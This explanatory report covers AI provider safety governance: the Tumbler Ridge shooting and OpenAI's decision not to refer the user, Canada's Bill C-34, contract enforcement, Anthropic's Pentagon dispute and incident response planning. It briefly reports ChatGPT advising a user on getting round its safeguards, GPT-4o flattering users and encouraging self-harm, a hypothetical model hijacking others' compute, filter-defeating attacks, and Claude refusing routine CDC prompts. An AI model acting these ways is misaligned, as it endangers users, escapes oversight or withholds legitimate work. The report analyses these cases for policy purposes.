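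OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold. The two versions could both be true, since a user can alarm reviewers without sending messages that meet the written criteria. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's detection worked and its reviewers were right to be alarmed, so the failure would lie in the criteria or with the managers who made the final decision.

OpenAI first argued that a court in British Columbia should hear the cases, because many of the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was based in California. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the cases.

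OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's behavior. It told the court that the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, Bot Mutiny reports. But Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had also advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot could easily refuse some requests and help with others over thousands of messages.

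The conversations may settle some of this. OpenAI refused to give them to the province, and later asked the court to keep them sealed. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal on the court papers that describe them, and allowed the parties to black out only weapons instructions and references to third parties. She noted that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force investigating the shooting, had not asked for secrecy. She did not rule in that order on whether OpenAI should have called the police. The two sides are still negotiating over the complete logs.

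### Does a chatbot provider have a duty to warn?

Under California law, psychotherapists have a duty to act when a patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI should have a similar duty because some people, including Van Rootselaar, used ChatGPT much as they would a therapist. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

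A chatbot provider most resembles a therapist in that both can learn of violent thoughts that a person has told nobody else. But a therapist has met the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger. The therapist's duty also depends on an identifiable victim. Unless Van Rootselaar's messages pointed to particular people, the plaintiffs could persuade the judge that ChatGPT resembles a therapist and still lose. OpenAI's current criteria are broader in this respect, because they allow a referral when the user has mentioned no target.

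OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots just as it covers books and video games. This argument might be a good answer to claims about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. It seems weaker against the claim that OpenAI's staff read a warning and kept quiet, because that claim has little to do with anyone's right to speak.

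OpenAI makes a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account and considered referring it to the police.

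A legal duty to report could make providers report too many users. If a company risks a lawsuit for every attacker it misses, but almost nothing when it sends the police to a harmless person, its safest policy is to report anyone who sounds violent. A court or parliament that creates such a duty would therefore need to say how strong the evidence must be.

### Canada's proposed rules

The Canadian government introduced its main response, Bill C-34, on June 10, 2026, but it is not yet law. The bill would require large chatbot services to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

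Providers would also have to publish a "digital safety plan" that covers, among other things, how they notify law enforcement, according to *Canada moves to regulate online safety* (2026), an overview by the Canadian law firm BLG. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for the worst offences.

The bill doesn't set a threshold for calling the police. Another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), describes a duty to publish policies and statistics rather than a duty to act. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes the clause on social media, which covers a company's criteria for notifying police "if any", so a company could apparently comply without having any. The company would also have to tell the regulator how many notifications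 it made and which police forces received them. British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

If these rules had applied in 2025, Canadians could have read OpenAI's referral criteria and objected to them before the attack, but OpenAI would still have been free not to call the police. The crisis rule might not have helped much either, if ChatGPT really did recommend professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times. An offer to talk to a person might have worked better than another recommendation, but Van Rootselaar could have declined it.

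The bill may still change. In early December a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Why providers might report more people

Relatives and teachers may notice that someone has changed, but the provider may be the only one who knows what that person has told a chatbot. The police can check things that OpenAI can't, such as whether the person has access to guns or whether anyone else has complained. Messages that look ambiguous to a reviewer in California might therefore alarm an officer who already knows the family. On this view, a good reason for the police to take a look is enough to justify a report, even if the provider isn't confident that an attack is coming.

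Tumbler Ridge also shows a flaw in requiring a threat to be imminent. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so OpenAI may have applied its threshold correctly. But when an attack is months away, the police have more time to investigate, talk to the family and arrange help. Requiring imminence therefore excludes some of the cases in which a referral could do the most good. OpenAI's new criteria still refer to "imminent violence", although they require less proof of it.

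It is much harder to know whether a referral would have saved anyone. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." That depends on what officers would have found in the summer of 2025, what the law would have allowed them to do about it, and whether any effect would have lasted until February. They might have taken away a weapon, or had a short conversation and closed the file. The case is good evidence that OpenAI missed a chance to warn the police, but weaker evidence that a warning would have saved anyone.

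### Why providers might hold back

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so even an accurate detector flags mostly harmless people. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone adds many novelists, gamers and angry teenagers for each additional attacker caught.

A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Officers expecting violence may arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis. A referral can also lead to prosecution. A Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The charge alone doesn't show whether she was dangerous.

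The San Francisco Focal reports that Anthropic gave police in San Francisco identifying information about users even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Because the threats were against Anthropic's own people and offices, the company had a stake in the decision to report them. It may have set a lower bar than it would for threats against a stranger, but outsiders can't check because there is no published threshold.

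Reporting more users also means staff read more private conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. One worker, Sarah, felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living. If OpenAI sent this group many more weak flags without hiring more people, the most urgent ones could wait longer. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a civil-liberties group's opinion piece in the Epoch Times, warns that the bill's unclear duties and large fines would push companies to monitor users more closely.

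Privacy is a weaker objection in Van Rootselaar's case because OpenAI's staff had already read her messages. Referring her would only have meant also telling the police who she was and what she had written. A lower threshold would mainly reduce the privacy of the other people whose conversations reviewers would have to open.

People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think doing so could lead to a police visit. Most of them would never have hurt anyone, and some would lose a source of encouragement to seek help. This concern is reasonable but hard to test, because logs don't show what people chose not to write. Van Rootselaar's case is only loosely relevant, since she was reacting to cautious answers rather than to any threat of a police visit. According to OpenAI, after a series of these answers she wrote that she disliked the recent updates and would use another AI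 model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Users who dislike a provider's precautions can easily leave, and the provider then learns nothing more about them.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to automatic referrals than to referrals made after human review. If two trained employees did conclude that Van Rootselaar was a credible threat, her case had already passed the review that removes most false flags. A sensible rule would be to refer a user when trained reviewers believe the user may seriously hurt someone, even if no victim or date has been named, and never to refer anyone on a classifier's flag alone. OpenAI's new criteria come close to this.

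No one yet knows how many harmless people such a rule would expose to a police visit. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be far more useful if it included both the number of referrals and what the police found after each one.

### Whether a ban alone makes anyone safer

A ban takes the chatbot away from a dangerous user, but it also stops the provider from seeing what that user does next. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June, but her complaint about the autumn 2025 updates came months later, so she must have written it on another account. By OpenAI's description, ChatGPT was answering her cautiously at the time. The company hadn't connected her with the person it had banned, so anyone reviewing the new account would have seen a user with no record.

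She then said she would move to another company's model. If she did, that company could not have known about the ban unless OpenAI told it. As far as the public evidence shows, the ban interrupted her use of ChatGPT but did not reduce the danger she posed.

Some banned users probably don't bother to open another account, and a person who relied on a chatbot for encouragement or help with planning might lose momentum. OpenAI's published totals don't show how many people return after a ban for violent content, and one notorious case can't establish how often bans fail.

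A provider could leave the account open so that staff can keep watching the user, but knowingly serving someone the provider considers dangerous is hard to defend unless the police know about it.

OpenAI has since added milder steps, which it announced on December 9, 2026. It warns users in the chat and temporarily pauses their accounts when the risk of violence seems to rise. A user whose account is paused can open another, as a banned user can, but has more reason to wait for the old one, where staff can still see the earlier messages. The pause also gives reviewers time to decide whether to call the police.

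## Can a provider enforce its rules on a company or a government?

Many people use a model through another company's product and never agree to the provider's rules. The provider has to enforce its rules on them through its contract with that company, which can be hard because the company may be a large source of the provider's income. Governments are even harder to control because they can also punish the provider.

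### What a business customer agrees to

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind both the customer and its users to the usage policy and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses Claude. If a third party sues Anthropic because one of the customer's users broke the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay. This gives the customer a financial reason to police its users, although the terms let it choose how.

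Anthropic can suspend a whole company over a single user's violation. It needs only a reasonable belief that the violation is happening, promises "reasonable efforts" to give notice, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. To end the contract, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice unless it believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, so in an emergency it would normally suspend the customer first.

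OpenAI took a gentler approach in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, under which it could ask the customer to suspend a particular user and act itself if the customer didn't do so promptly. If it had to restrict the customer's own access to stop a security emergency, it would try to do so no more than necessary. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a business's own administrators may be able to suspend people from its ChatGPT workspace, so the business can often deal with an offender before OpenAI has to.

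Identity checks are supposed to stop a banned or prohibited customer from signing up under another name. They work less well on companies than on people, because a company can own other companies. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that firms from countries Anthropic does not serve, including China, were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. A subsidiary's registration papers may be genuine, so the provider has to find out who controls the subsidiary.

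Ansari also points to a problem of scale. Proposals for identity checks on AI developers were mostly designed for cloud companies, which rent hardware for long training runs to a few large, identifiable customers. A provider that serves a finished model handles vast numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, so checking the account holder is much less useful.

### Extra conditions for the most capable models

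Providers can also attach stricter conditions to particular models. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on July 30, 2026, covers any feature that Google designates as "Advanced AI". Customers must accept the addendum before using such a feature, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing. Google may then keep the customer's prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days, outside the customer's account, and use software to check them for violations. Authorised staff can read the material where necessary. These terms override any earlier choice the customer made about how Google handles prompts.

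Google must give existing customers 30 days' notice before it designates a generally available feature. A company that can't accept the retention rule therefore has a month to find another model.

The addendum also covers resellers, which often hold the customer's account and data. A reseller must put equivalent obligations in its own contracts and give Google the right to enforce them directly. Anthropic (2024) offered Claude through Google Cloud under March 2024 terms that gave it figures on how much each customer used Claude, but not what the customer wrote. It could have noticed a sudden jump in traffic without being able to tell whether the cause was a popular new product or a malware operation.

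Accepting an addendum is different from passing a background check, and Google's text does not restrict the designated models to particular kinds of customer. A provider that knows its customer well can loosen its rules as well as tighten them. Anthropic built a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. Its policy for the US military allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

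According to the same order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, without this kind of tailoring, and the model refused some of its prompts. A question about a dangerous virus may be routine for an epidemiologist even if it would look alarming coming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

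### Why cutting off a company is harder

When a provider suspends a business customer, innocent users of that customer's product lose access too. They have no contract with the provider and probably no account from which to appeal, so they can only complain to the suspended company.

The provider also loses money when it bans a customer. Anthropic's estimate of its revenue from rule-breaking customers doesn't show how many of them were large companies, but losing one large customer costs more than losing thousands of private subscribers. Some providers have also monitored their larger customers less. A 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how staff look at flagged prompts, ask the customer to explain, and may suspend the customer if the abuse is severe or continues. But the process excluded customers who pay by invoice, an arrangement generally used by established businesses.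 The newer addendum doesn't have this exemption, although Google can still agree to different terms in writing.

In August 2025 Anthropic revoked its competitor OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface, according to the magazine Wired. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5's launch. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5 within days of the cutoff.

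The ban on OpenAI's use of Claude was unusually easy to carry out. OpenAI had its own models to fall back on, and few people outside the company depended on its access to Claude. A hospital software firm or a popular coding assistant would be much harder to ban.

### When a customer copies the model

Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to train competing models and from reselling it without approval. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also banned training rival models, with some exceptions. Companies that want a model's answers in bulk therefore tend to hide who they are. Anthropic traced such campaigns to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and to nearly 5,000 more linked to Alibaba.

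The contract mainly gives Anthropic grounds to ban a copier like this. Suing for damages looks much less promising, even if Anthropic can prove which company was behind the accounts. Anthropic's terms rule out claims for lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a company paid $1 million for Claude's answers and used them to build a model worth $100 million, it would, on a plain reading, owe Anthropic at most another $1 million.

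The limits apply only as far as the law allows, so an arbitrator might not apply them to deliberate fraud. Anthropic can also still ask for an order to stop the copying. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was stricter with copiers. It didn't rule out claims for lost profits against a customer who broke the restrictions, and its cap on damages didn't cover willful misconduct. Neither contract helps much if the copier is in a country whose courts won't enforce the result, which may be one reason Anthropic has worked so hard to make the copied answers less useful.

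### The two limits the Pentagon refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the US defence department that the government now calls the Department of War, tested whether a provider can make a state follow its usage policy. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

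Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything. If an official had used Claude to search through Americans' messages, Anthropic might have learned about it from news reports. Ansari gives all twenty mechanisms in the taxonomy, including the off-switch, a low rating against a state.

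In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address.

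Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

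Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology.

### Two designations and two courts

The government uses the label "supply-chain risk" to exclude suppliers whose products could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

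The department relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned cases under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
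| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's reasons thin and inconsistent. By the time she ruled, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked a back door into Claude once it was running on national security systems, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. Immediately after that declaration, the department was still negotiating with the company and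 wrote "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

The appeals court in Washington treated the lack of a back door differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that anyone might "manipulate" how a product works so that it stops doing what the buyer needs. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use an old version forever. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

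Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, a contractor that openly states what its product may not be used for is doing neither.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines a risk more narrowly. But the difference in wording between the two laws can't explain the disagreement on free speech, where the judges looked at largely the same events and disagreed about why the government had acted.

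On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

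### May a supplier restrict lawful government use?

The government's basic argument is that voters and legislators decide what the military may do, so Anthropic, an unelected software company, should not be able to forbid a legal use. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a more practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. In Thayer's view, a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but if it supplies a vital tool and keeps control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure the tool will work when they need it.

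The department had in mind an episode that followed the US operation in January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role Anthropic's technology had played in it. Emil Michael, a senior department official, wrote that this made him worry that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood.

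Anthropic could neither see an operation nor reach the model during one, so Michael's fear is poorly founded if he meant that the company would shut Claude down partway through. The fear makes more sense for later versions, which Anthropic could train to refuse certain tasks, but any provider could do that, including one that had agreed to "all lawful uses". The department could test each new version before relying on it, though testing may not reveal every refusal. Lin noted that this left the claim that the department could not trust Anthropic in particular.

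Anthropic's best argument is that Claude isn't ready to choose whom to kill. Anthropic has tested the model and knows something about how it fails, so its warning resembles a manufacturer's warning about the safe load of a crane. The argument works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did worry that Claude might collect more information than a user intended, but its main objection was that the law allows too much surveillance. The government can fairly reply that Congress should make that political judgement.

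The company had also been open about its terms. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and signed the $200 million agreement while both limits were in place, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If so, the limits would have restricted the department little in practice. The disagreement was mostly about who would decide whether a doubtful case counted as "mass surveillance".

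Both sides accept that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. Lin said so, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. It is harder to say whether the government may also blacklist a company for insisting on its own terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what might now count as a supply-chain risk.

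When a government runs a model where the provider can't monitor it, the provider's only real power is to refuse to sell. Blacklisting makes refusal far more expensive, because the provider can lose its other customers in the defence industry as well as the government. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A provider that has watched this case may well drop its limits before negotiations begin.

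## What does an incident response policy contain?

Bans and contracts don't prevent all harm, and when harm occurs the provider has to act quickly on incomplete information. An incident response policy settles in advance who will detect an incident, judge how serious it is, contain it, report it and learn from it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed an early version for AI models, with four stages adapted from cybersecurity. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a biological weapon, but a provider can use the same stages for smaller incidents.

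### The four stages

In the first stage, preparation, the provider puts one team in charge of the whole process. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre, which monitors a company's systems, usually day and night. With help from outside experts, the team works out how the model could cause severe harm and sets a threshold for each threat. In one example, the threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. If such evidence appears, the team calls an emergency meeting, and the provider moves everyone except safety-critical customers to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

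The team writes all this into a plan, which lists who will respond and which decisions each person can make alone. The plan should include any cloud company that runs the model, since Anthropic needed AWS's help to cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. Safety-critical customers also need a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Staff then train with the plan, including for behaviour nobody has predicted.

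During the second stage, monitoring and analysis, analysts watch the logs, retest the released model and follow user reports, news stories and the findings of outside researchers. They decide whether each alert is a real incident, a false alarm or something harmless, such as a security test the company ordered. They rank the real incidents by likely impact and report the serious ones, typically to the head of the centre and then to the chief information security officer. They should also record how each alert turned out. The team needs to know which alerts were false to tune its alarms, and a team that sees too many false alarms starts to ignore them.

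In the third stage, execution, the response team has to contain the harm and then remove its cause. In the pathogen case, disabling the account may contain the harm if the user hasn't shared the design, but not once the design is circulating. Removing the cause is still worthwhile then, because another user could ask the same question. The team also alerts government agencies and other providers whose models may have the same weakness. It should log what it knew when it made each decision, because almost any decision looks obvious afterwards.

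The fourth stage is recovery, when someone must decide whether to restore the model. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure and, ideally, outside testing of the repair. The provider may owe customers refunds. It also writes a review of what caused the incident and why its earlier threat analysis missed it, then updates the plan.

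A plan like this is cheap compared with most security measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks ways of improving AI security, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It places incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

### What each correction costs

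A "deployment correction" is anything a provider does to restrict a model it has released. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds, and each has its own drawbacks.

| Correction | What the provider does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks particular people, or admits only an approved list | Blocked users may return under another name; an approved list shuts out nearly everyone |
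| Limits on frequency | Caps the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications | Legitimate heavy users slow down or stop, and a single dangerous answer still gets through |
| Limits on features | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can take in, or stops customers from fine-tuning it | Filters block some harmless work, and products that need the feature break |
| Limits on uses | Prohibits high-stakes uses, or cuts the model off from the web and other tools | The provider must find out what its customers do, and some of them lose a whole product |
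| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts the power to its servers, or destroys it | Every product that depends on the model fails unless it has a fallback |

Providers can combine these. For example, a provider could let outside auditors keep fine-tuning a model after withdrawing the feature from everyone else.

Less drastic corrections are not always enough. In one hypothetical case, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the company's model starts giving out a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers limiting its model to approved customers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking for the attackers to break into those customers' accounts, so the company withdraws its model from everyone.

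A model gets harder to shut down as more people rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to shut down a model that runs inside thousands of products, especially if customers can move to a less cautious competitor. A sudden shutdown could also cause deaths in some industries.

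Contracts can add to the pressure to restore a dangerous model too early. If a provider has guaranteed that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, every hour offline costs it money. The provider can avoid this pressure by writing an exception for emergencies into the contract and by working out before release what it would owe each type of customer.

### Where cybersecurity methods fall short

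The four stages follow a 2012 guide to computer security incidents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST replaced that guide in April 2025 with one that makes incident response part of an organisation's everyday risk management. In November 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a framework for incidents involving AI systems.

Much of the older incident response practice works for AI with little change, including a team on duty around the clock, a process for escalating serious cases and a review afterwards. Sharing information is harder. In cybersecurity, a software maker warns the companies that use its product about a flaw before the public learns of it. An AI provider that discovers a new way around its safeguards may need to warn competing providers. O'Brien and colleagues think this may not happen without outside incentives such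 as regulation.

The bigger difference is that a model can cause harm without any intruder. When GPT-4o began to flatter users and encourage self-harm in April 2025, nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems, so a team that looked only for break-ins would have found nothing wrong. Some harms also build up so gradually that no single event looks like an incident.

Models are also hard to test because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a fault appears in 1 of every 200 answers to a prompt, a tester who repeats the prompt 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. An investigator who can't reproduce a fault that a user reported therefore shouldn't conclude that the user was mistaken.

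Investigators may not be able to repair a fault properly even when they can reproduce it. Programmers can often find and replace the faulty line in ordinary software, but nobody can pick out the faulty weights in a model in the same way. More training can steer the model away from dangerous answers, but it doesn't necessarily remove the underlying ability and may introduce new faults. Providers therefore often add a filter or return to an earlier version.

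But an earlier version may have the same fault if the cause is in training data or methods that both versions share. In another invented case in *Deployment corrections*, a company finds that its model has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts the model down and doesn't bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

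### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a provider has adopted the following severity scale, which is invented, like the incident that follows.

| Level | Condition | Who can act without asking | Time allowed for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wrong or offensive answers that are unlikely to hurt anyone | Duty analyst | Next working day |
| Medium | Repeated damage to one customer, such as lost files | Shift lead | 8 hours |
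| High | A credible risk of serious injury or very large losses | Head of security operations | 1 hour |
| Critical | Someone has suffered serious injury and it could happen again | Chief executive, or the head of security operations if the chief executive doesn't answer within 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

On a Monday morning the provider releases an updated model. One of its business customers uses the model in an app that helps nurses check medicine doses for children. At 14:10 a nurse reports that the app recommended ten times the correct dose. She noticed the error and didn't give the medicine.

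By 14:20 the duty analyst has rated the incident as high and called the head of security operations, who takes charge. A colleague saves the logs before any are automatically deleted, then the exact versions of the model, its filters and the tests it passed before release. The colleague also limits who can open or change these files and records the full exchange between the app and the model. This customer has zero data retention, so the provider must ask the customer to save the prompts.

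Other staff work on containment at the same time, because a child could be hurt before all of this is finished. At 14:50 they turn off dose calculations for this customer, whose nurses go back to using printed tables and consulting a pharmacist.

Testers then repeat the nurse's prompt 200 times and get the wrong dose twice. They record that result in the official log without guessing at a cause, such as "the update broke the model's arithmetic", because an early guess in the log can easily become the accepted explanation.

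At 18:30 a hospital using a different app reports that a child is in intensive care after a tenfold overdose. The incident is now critical. The chief executive is on a flight, so at 18:45 the head of security operations turns off dose calculations for every medical customer.

An engineer suggests returning these customers to the previous version of the model. The testers try it with the same prompt and get 300 correct answers in a row. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. A 1% error rate would be much too high for children's medicine, so the customers stay on their fallbacks.

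On Tuesday the team writes a preliminary report that separates what it has observed from what it infers. The team ranks the possible explanations, gives its confidence in each, and includes one investigator's objections to the ranking. The most likely explanation is that the updated model sometimes misreads a decimal comma as a thousands separator. Another is that the apps formatted the numbers badly. The provider would prefer the second explanation, so it gives an outside evaluator access to the evidence and the model. A lawyer works out which authorities the provider must tell, and by when.

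By Wednesday, customers are asking questions and a journalist has called. The provider announces which feature it has turned off, who is investigating and when it will give its next update. It gives health officials and the evaluator the full details. It could also publish the prompts after removing anything that identifies a patient, because nobody could misuse them. If the incident had involved a jailbreak, the provider would have had to share the prompts only with people who needed them for the investigation.

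The later review would have to examine why the tests before release missed the error, and should also consider whether the first response was too narrow. At 14:50 the provider protected only one customer, although every medical app that had received the update could have had the same problem. The scale helped the team act quickly but didn't cover how widely they should act.

### What providers have promised

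By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks. None of these frameworks contained a clear and detailed plan for incidents after release, according to Tech Policy Press (2024).

A year later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so clearer rules on decisions are evidently possible.

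Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say, or a veto, over major steps such as pausing development. They graded only what the companies had published, so the scores don't reflect private plans or whether a company follows its published one.

In 2025, the governance measures in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a commitment to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The equivalent list in version 3.4 of the policy (2026) omits this commitment and does not cover severity levels, drills or who may shut down a model that is already in use. Anthropic has kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to release models, and a channel through which staff can report breaches of the policy.

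Anthropic now covers incident response in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Moving it there may strengthen the commitment, because the *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, whereas California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks. It is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

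OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance document, outlines an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan that resembles the four stages fairly closely. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause. OpenAI writes a retrospective "if needed", whereas O'Brien and colleagues treat the review as a normal part of recovery.

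OpenAI keeps its incident response plan private and publishes only an outline. The outline doesn't include a severity scale, identify anyone who can order a shutdown, or mention drills. It is more specific about notifying outsiders. For each incident, OpenAI checks whether the law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else. The private plan probably goes further, since Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that OpenAI had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas. Some secrecy makes sense because an attacker could exploit a list of exact alarm settings, but there seems to be less reason to withhold which job title can shut a model down.

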